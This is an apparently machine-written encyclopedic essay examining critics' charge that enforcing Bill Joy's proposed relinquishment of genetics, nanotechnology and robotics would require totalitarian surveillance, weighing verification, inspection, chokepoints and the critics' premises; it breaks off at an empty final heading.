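# The objection that enforcing technological relinquishment would require totalitarian surveillance

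## The 2000 proposal and the terms of the dispute

In April 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity stop developing certain technologies because they were too dangerous to have. They were in genetics, nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms) and robotics, which included artificial intelligence. He called his proposal *relinquishment*, meaning deliberately not developing a technology or pursuing the knowledge that leads to it. Critics replied that nobody could enforce such a ban without watching everyone on the planet, and that a state able to do so would be a tyranny. Since 2023 opponents of proposals to pause or ban advanced AI have repeated this objection, the surveillance charge.

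Joy was an engineer who had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. Before that he had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and at Sun he contributed to the programming language Java. The proposal appeared as a long cover essay in *Wired*, a monthly technology magazine whose tone was usually enthusiastic.

### How the new technologies differ from the bomb

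Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, built the case on a comparison with twentieth-century weapons. Making a nuclear weapon requires mining and refining uranium or plutonium, and for a time it also required information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would remove these obstacles. They would not require rare materials or large facilities, so an individual or a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

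Self-replication added to the danger, because something that copies itself can do enormous damage from a single release, while a bomb goes off only once. Genetic engineering already uses the cell's copying machinery, and Joy's main worry there was an engineered plague. In nanotechnology, the feared device was the "assembler", a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, though none existed in 2000. Joy drew on a warning by Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the field, that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. In robotics, the fear was of an intelligent machine that could make evolved copies of itself. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying was a familiar fault that at worst took down a machine or a network. He expected it to do far more damage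 in the physical world.

Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories for military ends, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit and in competition with one another. Joy observed that there was no profit in publicising the dangers. The work also advanced in small steps, each sensible on its own, so no single step stood out as the one to refuse. Joy thought the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly, without a conspicuous final step like the Manhattan Project's large and difficult test explosion.

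Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment and rejected both. Spreading beyond Earth would abandon most people, and the emigrants might take the problem with them. Defensive shields, he thought, would take too long to develop and would be about as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

### The premise both sides share

Almost everything on Joy's list of dangers would also make a ban hard to police. If the work needs no rare material, the authorities have no mine or refinery to watch. If a small group can do it, the number of possible offenders approaches the whole population. Self-replication means that one missed violation may be enough to cause disaster, so the authorities cannot settle for catching most offenders, as they do with drug laws. And where thousands of firms do similar work for legitimate reasons, inspectors have to tell the forbidden projects from the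 permitted ones.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) is a set of voluntary safety rules from the nonprofit institute that Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology. It notes that limiting access to fissile material gives partial control over nuclear technology, while mature nanotechnology could run on carbon, which is everywhere.

Joy's critics mostly did not dispute this picture. In *Joy, to the World* (*Reason*, 2000), Virginia Postrel, the libertarian magazine's editor-at-large, agreed with Joy that the technologies could be frightening because production would be easy and decentralised, and the products could then replicate themselves. But she drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a ban on things that anyone can make anywhere would need "constant surveillance of every garage, every basement, every bathroom" on a planet of six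 billion potential developers.

The two of them largely agreed about the technology and disagreed about what to do. This is awkward for both sides. Advocates of relinquishment who emphasize the lone fanatic in a garage give critics their best evidence that a ban would require totalitarian surveillance. But if critics call the danger overblown because such things will always take a large laboratory and staff, they lose their reason for saying that a ban must reach into garages.

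Joy's own essay contains a possible way around the shared premise. His model of successful relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. As Joy told it, the reasoning was that these weapons would take an enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. If that pattern holds, enforcing a ban that begins before anyone has made the effort requires watching only the few organisations capable of it, while enforcing a later ban requires watching everyone who might copy the result. Joy wanted to act early because ideas can be copied freely once they are out. But he had also argued that the last step in GNR might turn out to be small and sudden, and to the extent that he was right, the early ban loses its advantage. Joy did not settle which description fits which technology, and the answer may differ for a virus, an assembler and a thinking machine.

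Critics often conflated the surveillance objection with the futility objection, which holds that a ban would fail however governments enforced it. *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), a message to an internet mailing list, quoted a commentator who thought that bans on research would need a "global police state even to fail plausibly". The quotation contains both objections, but they require different evidence. Someone might reluctantly accept a police state to avoid extinction if it made a ban work, but would have no reason to accept one if the ban would fail anyway.

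### What Joy proposed to give up

Joy wanted to hold back technologies that were too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he did not say which kinds. He wrote that if the species could first agree on what it wanted and where it was headed, it might then understand what it should relinquish. Some passages suggest a modest programme. Joy thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. His precedents were also modest. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban weapons but not biology or chemistry, so they are narrower than a limit on the pursuit of knowledge. Postrel made a related point in Reason, that the United States gave up biological weapons without closing its Centers for Disease Control or ceasing to inoculate its troops.

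Readers filled the gap in different ways. A report in Salon (2000) described a call for "limiting or regulating research". Postrel took the message to be that research must stop. Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology through technology, read Joy as giving up all three fields and everything associated with them (*Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, Extropy Institute, 2000). Huang's interview with Joy for *New Scientist*, *How much do we need to know?* (2006), summed up his message as limiting access to dangerous information and technologies. These policies would need different amounts of policing. A government can regulate research by licensing laboratories, and it can limit access by controlling who may order a material or read a file. The surveillance charge fits best if relinquishment means ending a whole field of science everywhere,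 which goes further than either measure.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, supplied the terms for the dispute over scope. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) said that he and Joy agreed that technology should progress and that its dangers were real. Any disagreement, he wrote, was over the "granularity" of relinquishment. Broad relinquishment means giving up an entire field, such as nanotechnology, and its potential benefits to medicine and industry, while fine-grained relinquishment means giving up only specific dangerous designs or experiments within a field.

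Kurzweil rejected broad relinquishment. He argued that a general trend towards smaller components leads to nanotechnology, and that countless separate projects are advancing it, so there is no central effort to shut down. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He supported fine-grained relinquishment, and used nanotechnology as a worked example.

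*Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) records that the Foresight Institute had published its guidelines in June 2000. One rule, which Kurzweil later quoted to the US Congress, was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Jacobstein's later draft shows how narrow such a prohibition can be. It defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery to build devices like itself and the design instructions for doing so, with the means to interpret them. A device that lacks either falls outside the definition. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", the machine has to receive its instructions from a central source, so copying stops if the source stops transmitting. Another design makes the machine depend on a substance that does not occur in nature,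 so that an escaped copy cannot keep working.

Both protect well against accidents but much less against someone who means harm. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil described the ways around them. A hostile designer could, for instance, enlarge the machine's memory until it held the full instructions and could pass them on to its copies. The broadcast architecture also has no counterpart in natural biology, where every cell carries its own code. More saw a place for fine-grained limits as long as they were voluntary, and expected less cautious developers to ignore them.

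A narrow ban therefore hinders science and medicine far less than a broad one, but it does not necessarily require less surveillance. A rule against one feature of one kind of machine still applies to everyone who could build that machine, and the forbidden version may look very similar to the permitted one.

### Inspecting places and watching people

*Verification* is how the parties to a ban check that the others are keeping it. It includes declarations, inspections, sensors and intelligence. In sport, for example, athletes agree not to take certain drugs, and the authorities test samples and follow up tips. Joy expected relinquishment to need verification on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy.

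*Inspection* is a form of verification in which inspectors check declared or suspected facilities under agreed rules. A health inspector, for example, visits a restaurant kitchen, looks in the refrigerator and writes a report. The owner accepted such visits when opening the restaurant, and the inspector's authority does not extend to the cook's home.

*Mass surveillance* is continuous watching of people in general, whether or not anyone suspects them. An example would be opening every letter in the post in case one contains a threat. Kurzweil gave a real example in 2000, when he wrote that intelligence agencies were already using automated word-spotting to monitor a substantial flow of telephone calls.

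These last two differ in kind, and adding inspectors does not close the gap. Tripling the number of food inspectors in a city makes its restaurants cleaner but reveals nothing about what people cook at home. To find that out, inspectors would have to enter the homes of people who never applied for a licence and whom nobody suspects, where they would also see much that has nothing to do with food.

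Work that can go on anywhere pushes a government from the first towards the second, especially when the work is *dual-use*, meaning usable for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Some fertilisers can also be used to make bombs, so finding a sack in a barn doesn't show whether the farmer intends harm. The authorities can respond by learning more about the people who buy fertiliser. They can also focus on the product, by changing its formula or making sellers record large purchases, without intruding on the farmer's private life.

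Joy had asked for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but much bigger. Writing in Reason, Postrel went directly from this to surveillance of every garage and bathroom, linking the two with the phrase "in other words". Her restatement is fair if people can do the banned work in a bathroom and if nothing they need for it passes through a place that inspectors can visit. Whether both conditions hold is a factual question that has to be answered separately for each technology.

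The word *totalitarian* implies more than surveillance. It describes a state that seeks control over all of life, with no independent courts, press or opposition to check it. In such a state, even a chess club answers to the ruling party, and a member who loses a job over a joke cannot turn to a judge or a newspaper. Mass surveillance can exist without a totalitarian state. When Kurzweil wrote about word-spotting, Americans were arguing openly over Carnivore, the FBI's system for reading e-mail, and a totalitarian government would not have allowed that debate.

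## What Joy conceded about verification and privacy

Joy raised the problem of enforcement before his critics did. Near the end of the *Wired* essay, after arguing that relinquishment was the only realistic course, he spent five short paragraphs on how to verify compliance. He called verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one". He said governments had already done much of the relevant work for the Biological Weapons Convention and other treaties, and that the remaining task was to apply it to technologies that were more commercial than military.

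### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Joy's general rule was that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of distinguishing relinquished activities from legitimate ones. An inspector can easily recognise forbidden work that looks like nothing else. But when the work looks like ordinary research, the inspector has to find out what it is for, which means reading notebooks, questioning staff and following a project over time. Enforcing a ban on such work therefore intrudes more on privacy, even when the number of laboratories is the same.

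Nobody could apply this rule to Joy's proposal as a whole, because he had not said which knowledge he wanted to give up. The rule would give very different results for a ban on growing smallpox and a ban on studying how viruses spread.

The rule also assumes that dangerous projects can be told apart from legitimate ones. Joy spoke at a forum in San Francisco in February 2001. Richard Scheinin wrote about it for the *San Jose Mercury News*, and Billings (2001) forwarded his account to a mailing list in *Re: Bill Joy again*. Scheinin mentioned Australian scientists who had been trying to engineer a contraceptive vaccine for laboratory mice and had accidentally created a disease that killed them. An inspector who visited before the accident would have correctly judged the project legitimate. Joy worried about such cases more than about villains. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000),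 he said that he feared a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw, and that this was harder to police. Checking people's intentions does not help in such cases. A ban would have to cover the whole class of experiments, which brings it closer to the broad relinquishment that Kurzweil rejected.

### Why 1945 looked simpler

Joy thought that the people who tried to control nuclear technology in 1945 had faced an easier task. Its civil and military uses were reasonably easy to separate. Atomic tests were conspicuous and radioactivity was easy to measure, so outsiders could detect tests without entering the country. American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949. Weapons research could also take place in national laboratories such as Los Alamos, which kept the results secret for as long as possible.

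GNR had none of these advantages. Joy could not imagine companies leaving such profitable fields to government laboratories, and an engineered microbe in a sealed flask emits nothing an aircraft could detect. In *Killjoy* (2000), a Salon interview from the month after the essay reached newsstands, he counted seven differences between GNR and nuclear technology and said each made regulation harder.

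One of the seven was that a release could not be undone. The Americans learned from the debris of 1949 that they were too late to stop a Soviet bomb, but they still had time to respond. Evidence that a self-replicating organism has escaped might come too late for any response, so inspectors would have to find the work while it was still in the laboratory. Even the easier problem of controlling nuclear work had not been solved. Joy himself recounted how the postwar plan to put that work under an international agency failed.

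### A model without inspectors

Joy had in mind a regime "similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". The comparison is weak because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection regime. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Joy also cited, does have inspectors.

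Taken literally, Joy's proposal called for a very large version of a verification system that did not exist. Extending the treaty's promises to more technologies would neither threaten privacy nor detect violations. He probably meant the system of declarations and laboratory visits that governments were then negotiating to add to the treaty, since only something of that sort would cause the loss of privacy he predicted. Those talks collapsed in 2001. On this reading, his claim that the problem was solvable relied on a method that no one had yet made work for biological weapons alone, and he was proposing to extend it to three commercial industries.

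### Privacy, trade secrets and cyberspace

Joy conceded that the verification his proposal required would "inevitably" conflict with individual privacy and with the desire to keep information proprietary. He expected strong resistance to "this loss of privacy and freedom of action".

The sentence covers both a company's interest in keeping its designs from competitors and a person's interest in being left alone, which need different protection. Inspecting a biotechnology firm mostly threatens the company's interest. Joy offered companies new protection for intellectual property in return, but he offered individuals nothing comparable beyond the argument that verification would protect everyone.

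He also wrote that verifying "certain GNR technologies" would have to happen in cyberspace as well as at physical facilities because, as he told Walker, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were all becoming computational. If the dangerous object is a design file, inspectors who visit the laboratory may miss it.

But Joy did not say what checking cyberspace would involve. Inspectors might examine a company's design files and gene databases under agreed rules, which would extend ordinary inspection to computers. Or an agency might monitor what anyone downloads, runs or sends, which would be mass surveillance. Joy was probably thinking of companies, since his next sentence is about proprietary information. However, he also feared individuals with powerful computers, which suggests monitoring them too. His sentence about cyberspace is therefore the best support in the essay for the surveillance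 charge.

### What the remedies could detect

Joy put the most weight on transparency as a remedy. If firms opened their laboratories and records, inspectors could find a forbidden project at a known site or notice that a company's purchases did not match its declared work. But they would learn nothing about undeclared sites or people who belonged to no firm.

Joy wanted new protection for intellectual property to make transparency bearable, since a firm that can lose its secrets to a rival will resist inspection. The protection would not detect violations by itself. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, an early reaction to the essay, described this idea as interesting and the verification regime as impractical. Joy gave Salon the example of a patent that the authorities would not publish, so that a company studying a virus could own its results without telling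 the world how the virus worked. But he immediately added that he did not see how anyone could enforce a secret patent, and that it reminded him of Kafka and of trials in which the accused do not know the charge. The example also shows that he wanted companies to be open with inspectors but not with the public, which would make the arrangement harder for outsiders to check.

Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. Such an oath might dissuade a conscientious researcher, but it wouldn't help anyone detect a researcher who broke it. When Joy repeated the idea at a conference in Maine, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* noted that a London group had already written such an oath. The London oath opens with a vow to practise "with conscience and dignity", which leaves signers to decide which projects would violate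 it.

*Whistleblowing* is the only one of these remedies that could expose a hidden programme. Joy asked scientists to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. This doesn't require cameras or opening people's mail, and the more people a project employs, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. It fails when everyone on a team shares the same purpose or when someone works alone.

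These measures would work best on companies and large laboratories, but the lone individual Joy describes in his *Wired* essay could escape all of them.

### From verification to insurance and secrecy

Joy sounded less confident outside the essay. In an interview just before it appeared, he told Markoff (2000) of the *New York Times* that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. He told Salon that individuals could not be free to use anything so powerful, so "something has to be restricted". That could be people's actions, the information or the tools. These require very different policing, because controlling a tool may mean supervising its makers, while controlling actions means watching anyone who might act.

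Over the next few years, Joy moved towards supporting restrictions on information. Castillo reports in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* that Joy stopped short of proposing a body to govern technology in a speech at Harvard in May 2000. But he said that once computer code could be a weapon, the law would have to distinguish speech from weapons more precisely, and that Americans might have to amend the Constitution. At the San Francisco forum the following February, he proposed limiting free speech to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. Critics called him an enemy of the open society, and Billings quotes his reply: "What are we getting from society if we can't protect it from these kooks?"

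At the same forum Joy suggested making companies count the risk of catastrophe as a cost. By 2004 he was proposing that businesses be required to insure against catastrophe if their peers judged their research risky, according to Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT*, which summarised a magazine profile by Jon Gertner. He also proposed giving guilds of scientists the authority to withhold dangerous information, such as the genetic code of plague. A firm might then have to stop because a guild refused it data, or because it could not afford the premium.

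In his TED talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) went further and proposed insurance as a replacement for regulation, which he said probably would not work. The maker of a new drug would have to convince an actuary, rather than a regulator, that it was safe. Scientists, engineers and business people would be personally and legally accountable for the consequences of their actions. In an interview at the same conference, he described the policy to Huang as "less regulation and more accountability".

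This reversed a position he had taken in 2000. A footnote to the *Wired* essay cites a paper by David Forrest on strict liability, the legal rule that a developer must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was not at fault. Forrest had argued that no developer could pay for destroying the biosphere, so under this rule nobody should develop nanotechnology. Joy concluded, uncomfortably, that only government regulation was left.

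Insurance has the same problem. Suppose a line of research has a one in 10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, more than most laboratories could pay, and no insurer could pay the claim after a disaster. A premium that high would in effect ban the research, which may be what Joy wanted for the worst cases, since he told Huang that the most expensive products would be withdrawn. But someone would still have to find the laboratories that operated without insurance, and people planning an attack would not buy it.

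Limits on information would reach further, but they would require less surveillance than the essay's regime as long as few people have the information. A government can supervise the journals and databases that hold a pathogen's sequence without monitoring their readers at home. This restricts free speech more than privacy. Once the sequence is public, enforcing the limit would mean searching private computers for copies. In the TED talk, Joy complained that anyone could already download the gene sequences of pathogens, and he mentioned an article he had written with Kurzweil on the danger of publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

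### A loss of privacy, but not a police state

Joy did not accept that relinquishment had to end in tyranny. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for *Wired*, Reiss (2003) noted that Joy had criticised the war on terrorism for infringing civil liberties, and asked whether he wanted something similar for technology. Joy answered that he wanted scientific communities to police themselves, not the government to do it. He said that centralised strategies did not work, citing Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to find terrorists by searching large collections of personal records.

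He also feared that governments would create a police state in the name of protecting people from terrorists, and said that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. In the 2006 TED talk, he made the same argument about the rule of law, saying that abandoning it to fight such threats would mean giving up "the thing that makes civilization".

Joy conceded a real loss of privacy and freedom of action, and later some loss of free speech, but he never conceded that relinquishment would require totalitarian rule. Critics cannot fairly cite him in support of that claim, but his position does not show that a workable regime could do without such rule. Self-policing by scientists is far weaker than the verification he had called for in 2000, and he never explained how the two fitted together. He told Reiss that he had written a second book manuscript,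 this time about solutions, and was holding it back because the solutions did not satisfy him.

Joy's best answer to the charge was to argue for an early ban. He told Salon that managing many companies with dangerous technology in their laboratories would be difficult but "not inconceivable", whereas managing every person in the world was inconceivable. He had no method of enforcing a ban against an individual who got hold of the technology anyway. By 2006 he was saying that no limitation would stop a crazy person and that society also needed defences. His venture-capital firm had by then raised $200 million to invest in them.

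## The surveillance charge and its five premises

Joy expected verification to require people to give up some privacy. His critics thought it would end free society, though they gave different reasons and did not always mean the same thing by that claim.

One of the earliest reactions to Joy's essay concerned politics more than enforcement. On 15 March 2000, Peter Trei, who worked for the computer security company RSA Security, sent a message titled *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (Trei, 2000) to two cryptography mailing lists. He respected Joy and urged readers to take him seriously, but he called the essay "manna from heaven" for those who wanted to tighten control over people, and he was sure that opponents of privacy and anonymity would cite it. They could do that even if a ban needed no surveillance, so Trei's worry was not yet the surveillance charge.

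### How each critic reached tyranny

Virginia Postrel made the charge in Reason, where she called Joy's prescriptions "breathtakingly naive, blinkered, and totalitarian". Much of her argument was about why people would break a ban. Governments would want the technologies as weapons. China and India would invest heavily in nanotechnology for the material plenty it promised, and some rich eccentric would always pay for research that might let him live forever or cure someone he loved. If so many people had a reason to break the ban, and private individuals could do it as well as governments, inspectors would have to look everywhere.

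Motive matters as much as ease. Few people want nerve gas, so a ban on it has few potential offenders. A ban on technologies that might cure cancer would turn people who mean no harm into offenders, and their neighbours would be less likely to report them.

Postrel gave three examples to show how hard the search would be: a man suspected of bombing an abortion clinic, whom the police could not find in the hills of North Carolina; the cocaine facilities of Central America; and Baghdad, where she said a government could hide banned weapons despite treaties and inspectors. The Iraqi example is weaker now, because American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no active programme to make such weapons. All three are examples of authorities failing to find what they are looking for. They suggest that people would get away with breaking a ban, but they do not show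 that enforcing it would end in tyranny.

Postrel also used "totalitarian" in a sense that has little to do with surveillance. Joy had hoped that people could agree on a direction for the species. She thought six billion people with their own purposes never could, and she saw his hope as a small elite's plan for everyone else and "a call for a static world". If she was right, Joy's ideal was totalitarian regardless of how much surveillance verification would require.

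In an essay published for the Extropy Institute on 7 May 2000, Max More argued at length that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. He added in a parenthesis that in practice it "would result in authoritarian control while still failing to achieve its ...", but left that third objection for a separate response.

The essay gives some idea of what More meant. He thought it obvious that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, health and military power. He therefore called Joy's plan a "utopian fantasy" and said that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He also complained that Joy had not named the methods that earlier enemies of knowledge had used: burning books, forbidding people to read dangerous ideas and putting science under state control. These are mostly methods of censorship, and a government can burn books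 without watching people in their homes.

The separate response does not seem to have appeared. Eleven days after the essay, More (2000) repeated in a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, that relinquishment would not help humanity survive and was unethical, but he left out authoritarian control. He may have made the argument in private. Before reading Joy's essay, he told a mailing list that he belonged to an e-mail group run by *Wired* that included Joy, and that he would join its discussion of the piece. His closest later statement to the argument is about AI. The online piece *ai apocalypse* (2023) quotes him calling a six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures even worse, especially bombing data centres and jailing people. There he objects to force but does not explain how a ban turns a free country into an authoritarian one, which the missing response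 would have had to do.

In March 2001 George Gilder and Richard Vigilante, two American writers on technology and business, predicted a national security state. The term usually means a government that puts secrecy and defence ahead of ordinary freedoms. The United States developed much of such a state in the 1940s, partly to build and guard the atomic bomb, but kept its courts, newspapers and elections. Gilder and Vigilante's prediction could therefore come true without totalitarian rule.

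Ray Kurzweil did not make the charge at first. *Wired* printed about ten pages of replies to Joy, from 85 readers, in its July 2000 issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to a transhumanist mailing list, reproduces several of them. Kurzweil's letter already argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, and he repeated the argument almost word for word that October in a longer essay answering Joy, but neither text calls relinquishment totalitarian.

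That language appeared in April 2003, when Kurzweil told a US House committee that giving up nanotechnology would require "a Brave New World totalitarian scenario". *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (Kurzweil, 2004) extended the claim in February 2004 to all three of Joy's fields, which he said nobody could stop without "adopting a totalitarian system". In a 2005 book he wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop them.

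In 2003 Kurzweil told the committee that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts rather than as a single field, so giving it up would mean giving up essentially all technology, which only a totalitarian government could enforce. This argument depends on a very wide definition of nanotechnology. Earlier in the same testimony, he had said that the word now covered almost any technology with key features smaller than about 100 nanometres, including ordinary electronics. A ban on nanotechnology in that sense would close every advanced chip factory. But Joy feared machines that copy themselves, and a government could ban those without affecting the chip industry.

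The allusion to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) does not quite fit either. The rulers of the novel's world state restrict science to keep society stable, so the novel is a fair comparison for a ban on knowledge. It is a much weaker comparison for surveillance, because the rulers keep people docile mainly by conditioning them from birth and giving them a pleasant drug.

Relinquishment could also lead to tyranny if the enforcers had to keep the technology everyone else had given up. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, wrote in the letters to *Wired* that kinds of relinquishment that require "nonrelinquished enforcement" are probably bad. He did not elaborate, but this is presumably what he meant. An agency that hunts for microscopic machines, for example, may need microscopic machines of its own. It would then have both the power to search and a monopoly on a dangerous technology.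 A ban that inspectors could enforce with ordinary instruments would avoid this problem.

### The argument in full

None of these critics set out every step. With the gaps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A ban works only if it stops nearly everyone everywhere.
2. Small groups can do the banned work with common equipment, and it looks like permitted work.
3. Enforcement must therefore watch private places, communications and research in general.
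4. Watching on that scale requires totalitarian rule or produces it.
5. Such rule is worse than the danger, or there are ways to meet the danger at less cost to liberty.

If all five are true, governments should not try to enforce relinquishment.

The demand that a ban stop nearly everyone comes from self-replication, because a single release could spread around the world. If six people a year attempted a release and the authorities stopped nine out of ten, one would succeed about every 20 months.

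However, the standard depends on what the ban is for. In his letter to *Wired*, Kurzweil defended fine-grained relinquishment by arguing that it "will give us more time to develop the necessary defensive technologies", though he admitted that it would not solve the problem by itself. He was judging a restriction by how much it delayed the danger, and a restriction can do that even if some people evade it. More and Postrel held Joy's broader ban to a stricter standard, requiring it to work everywhere and permanently. A supporter of relinquishment who wants only a 20-year delay can reject that standard, although even a temporary ban fails if someone releases a plague before it ends.

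The premise about small groups contains two claims, that the work is easy enough for many people to do at home and that it resembles legitimate work. Only the first gives inspectors a reason to search homes. If a forbidden experiment needs a large laboratory but looks just like the permitted experiment on the next bench, inspectors will have to intrude on the laboratory, as Joy expected, but they will have no reason to visit anyone's home.

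In 2000 that claim was a forecast. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, and Dave Kopel, of the Independence Institute think tank, wrote about nanotechnology that July in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, published in National Review Online. They said that people could do the research secretly, on small budgets and in places that were hard to spot. They also observed that the technology existed only in computer models and some very early practical work. Nobody had built an assembler, so nobody knew how large a laboratory it would take.

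Even if the work is easy and a ban must stop nearly everyone, the authorities might be able to enforce it by watching a *chokepoint* instead of private places. A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or supplier that the banned activity requires. Postrel came close to this idea. Her list of what a serious treatment of the subject would cover included whether engineers could prevent indefinite replication by making nanotechnology depend on external energy sources. If an illicit machine also needed such a source, inspectors could watch the source instead of basements. She did not say how an answer would affect her argument.

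Critics who say mass surveillance would mean totalitarian rule may be making either of two claims. One is that only a totalitarian government could set up so much surveillance, because free voters would never accept it. The other is that a free government could set it up but would not stay free, because officials who knew that much about everyone would use it against their opponents. The critics of 2000 offered little evidence for either claim.

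They also expected coercion because a worldwide ban must bind countries that do not want it. But coercing a foreign country is different from oppressing one's own people. A government could bomb a laboratory abroad without spying on its own citizens. That may be a terrible idea, as More said of bombing data centres, but the reason is the risk of war.

Critics need to establish only one of the two alternatives in the final premise. More came closest to arguing that tyranny would be worse than the danger. He wrote that he found mere survival inadequate, and that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who valued the unfettered search for knowledge. This is hard to accept when the danger is extinction, which would also end the search for knowledge. The argument is more persuasive if the danger is smaller or the tyranny would be permanent.

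Most of the critics preferred to argue that there were less drastic ways to meet the danger. Postrel wanted "a portfolio of resilient responses", and More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves. Kurzweil used the example of computer viruses. In October 2000 he estimated that the damage they did was much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of the computers and networks they infected, and he credited a defensive "immune system" that had grown up in an industry with almost no regulation. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that more people write them for that reason, and that the response is more relaxed than it would be to a lethal threat.

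The reply covers motive and effort but leaves out recovery. When antivirus software fails to stop a new virus for a few days, most victims can recover by cleaning their machines or restoring their files. There might be no second chance after a failed defence against an engineered plague.

### What Joy had already granted

Postrel complained that Joy's arguments contradicted his prescriptions, and her complaint had some basis on the first two premises. Joy told Walker in 2000 that "perhaps almost everybody" would be able to use the new technologies to make things with far-reaching consequences. He said the barrier to entry would fall and finally disappear as biology and nanotechnology became computational. He thought harm could start with a nation, a company, a group or an individual, or with two harmless things that combined unexpectedly.

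In the same interview he came close to granting that a ban must stop nearly everyone. He said he distrusted defensive technology because attackers have the advantage. A defence has to be perfect, and protection from viruses means stopping every one. The same reasoning applies to a ban. Inspection is also a defence, so if he is right, it looks hopeless too, because at least one laboratory will escape detection.

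Joy could answer that he was talking about the future. He told Walker that biologists still needed laboratory experiments, and that this barrier would disappear only "over time". He had conceded that almost anyone would eventually be able to do the work, and he argued for acting early because few could do it yet.

He granted part of the third premise when he wrote that verification would have to extend into cyberspace and would reduce people's privacy and freedom of action. He never said it would have to extend into homes, or granted that it would lead to totalitarian rule.

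He was divided on the last premise. He valued the rule of law too highly to give it up for safety, so he was close to the critics on how bad tyranny would be. But in 2000 he rejected their claim that defensive technology could meet the danger with less sacrifice. His disagreement with Postrel about enforcement is therefore over how far inspectors would have to go beyond companies and laboratories, and whether a country could remain free if they did.

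### Objections about failure and backfire

Someone can think relinquishment would fail without thinking it would be tyrannical. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, a message to a mailing list, Butler (2001) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, who called the threats Joy described "more or less real" and his remedies "unworkable". Yudkowsky did not mention surveillance in that passage. He raised only the futility objection, which would be just as strong if every inspector respected privacy.

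Reynolds and Kopel made a different objection, that a ban could backfire. They cited the Soviet biological weapons programme, which by their account grew sharply after a 1972 treaty outlawed such weapons. They argued that while both superpowers had such weapons, neither gained much from having more, but once the Americans seemed likely to keep their promise, a country that cheated could hope for a decisive advantage. They expected outlaws and terrorists to reason the same way about nanotechnology, so that relinquishment "would probably accelerate the progress of destructive nanotechnology".

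Their argument lends some support to the surveillance charge, although they did not say that a ban would require surveillance or end in tyranny. If anything, their example suggests that the treaty had too little verification, since it provided for no inspections. A supporter of relinquishment who accepts their point will want stricter enforcement, because a ban that makes cheating more rewarding must also make it harder.

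The Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes another version of the backfire argument, from Reynolds. He thought dangerous uses might have the advantage in the early days of nanotechnology, but that the mature technology could probably contain them. Limits like those Joy proposed might slow constructive work and lengthen "the window of vulnerability".

How a ban affects the world's exposure to dangerous machines depends on whom it delays. Suppose that without a ban the machines would arrive in year 10 and defences in year 15, leaving the world exposed for five years. If honest laboratories obey the ban and outlaws mostly ignore it, the machines might arrive in year 12 and the defences in year 25, which extends the exposure to 13 years. If the ban delays everyone equally, the exposure still lasts five years but starts later. If the authorities stop the dangerous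 designs while defensive research continues, the exposure shrinks. Reynolds assumed a ban that outlaws evade. Stricter enforcement weakens his argument, but it also makes the surveillance charge more applicable.

Evidence against one of these objections may not answer the others. A ban that held would show that bans are not always futile, but it would not answer the surveillance charge if only a police state could have enforced it. To answer that charge, a supporter of relinquishment needs an example of a ban that held in countries that stayed free. The ban must also have covered something small groups could have made, because critics can accept that inspectors are able to monitor a uranium plant.

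### Can a ban be both tyrannical and useless?

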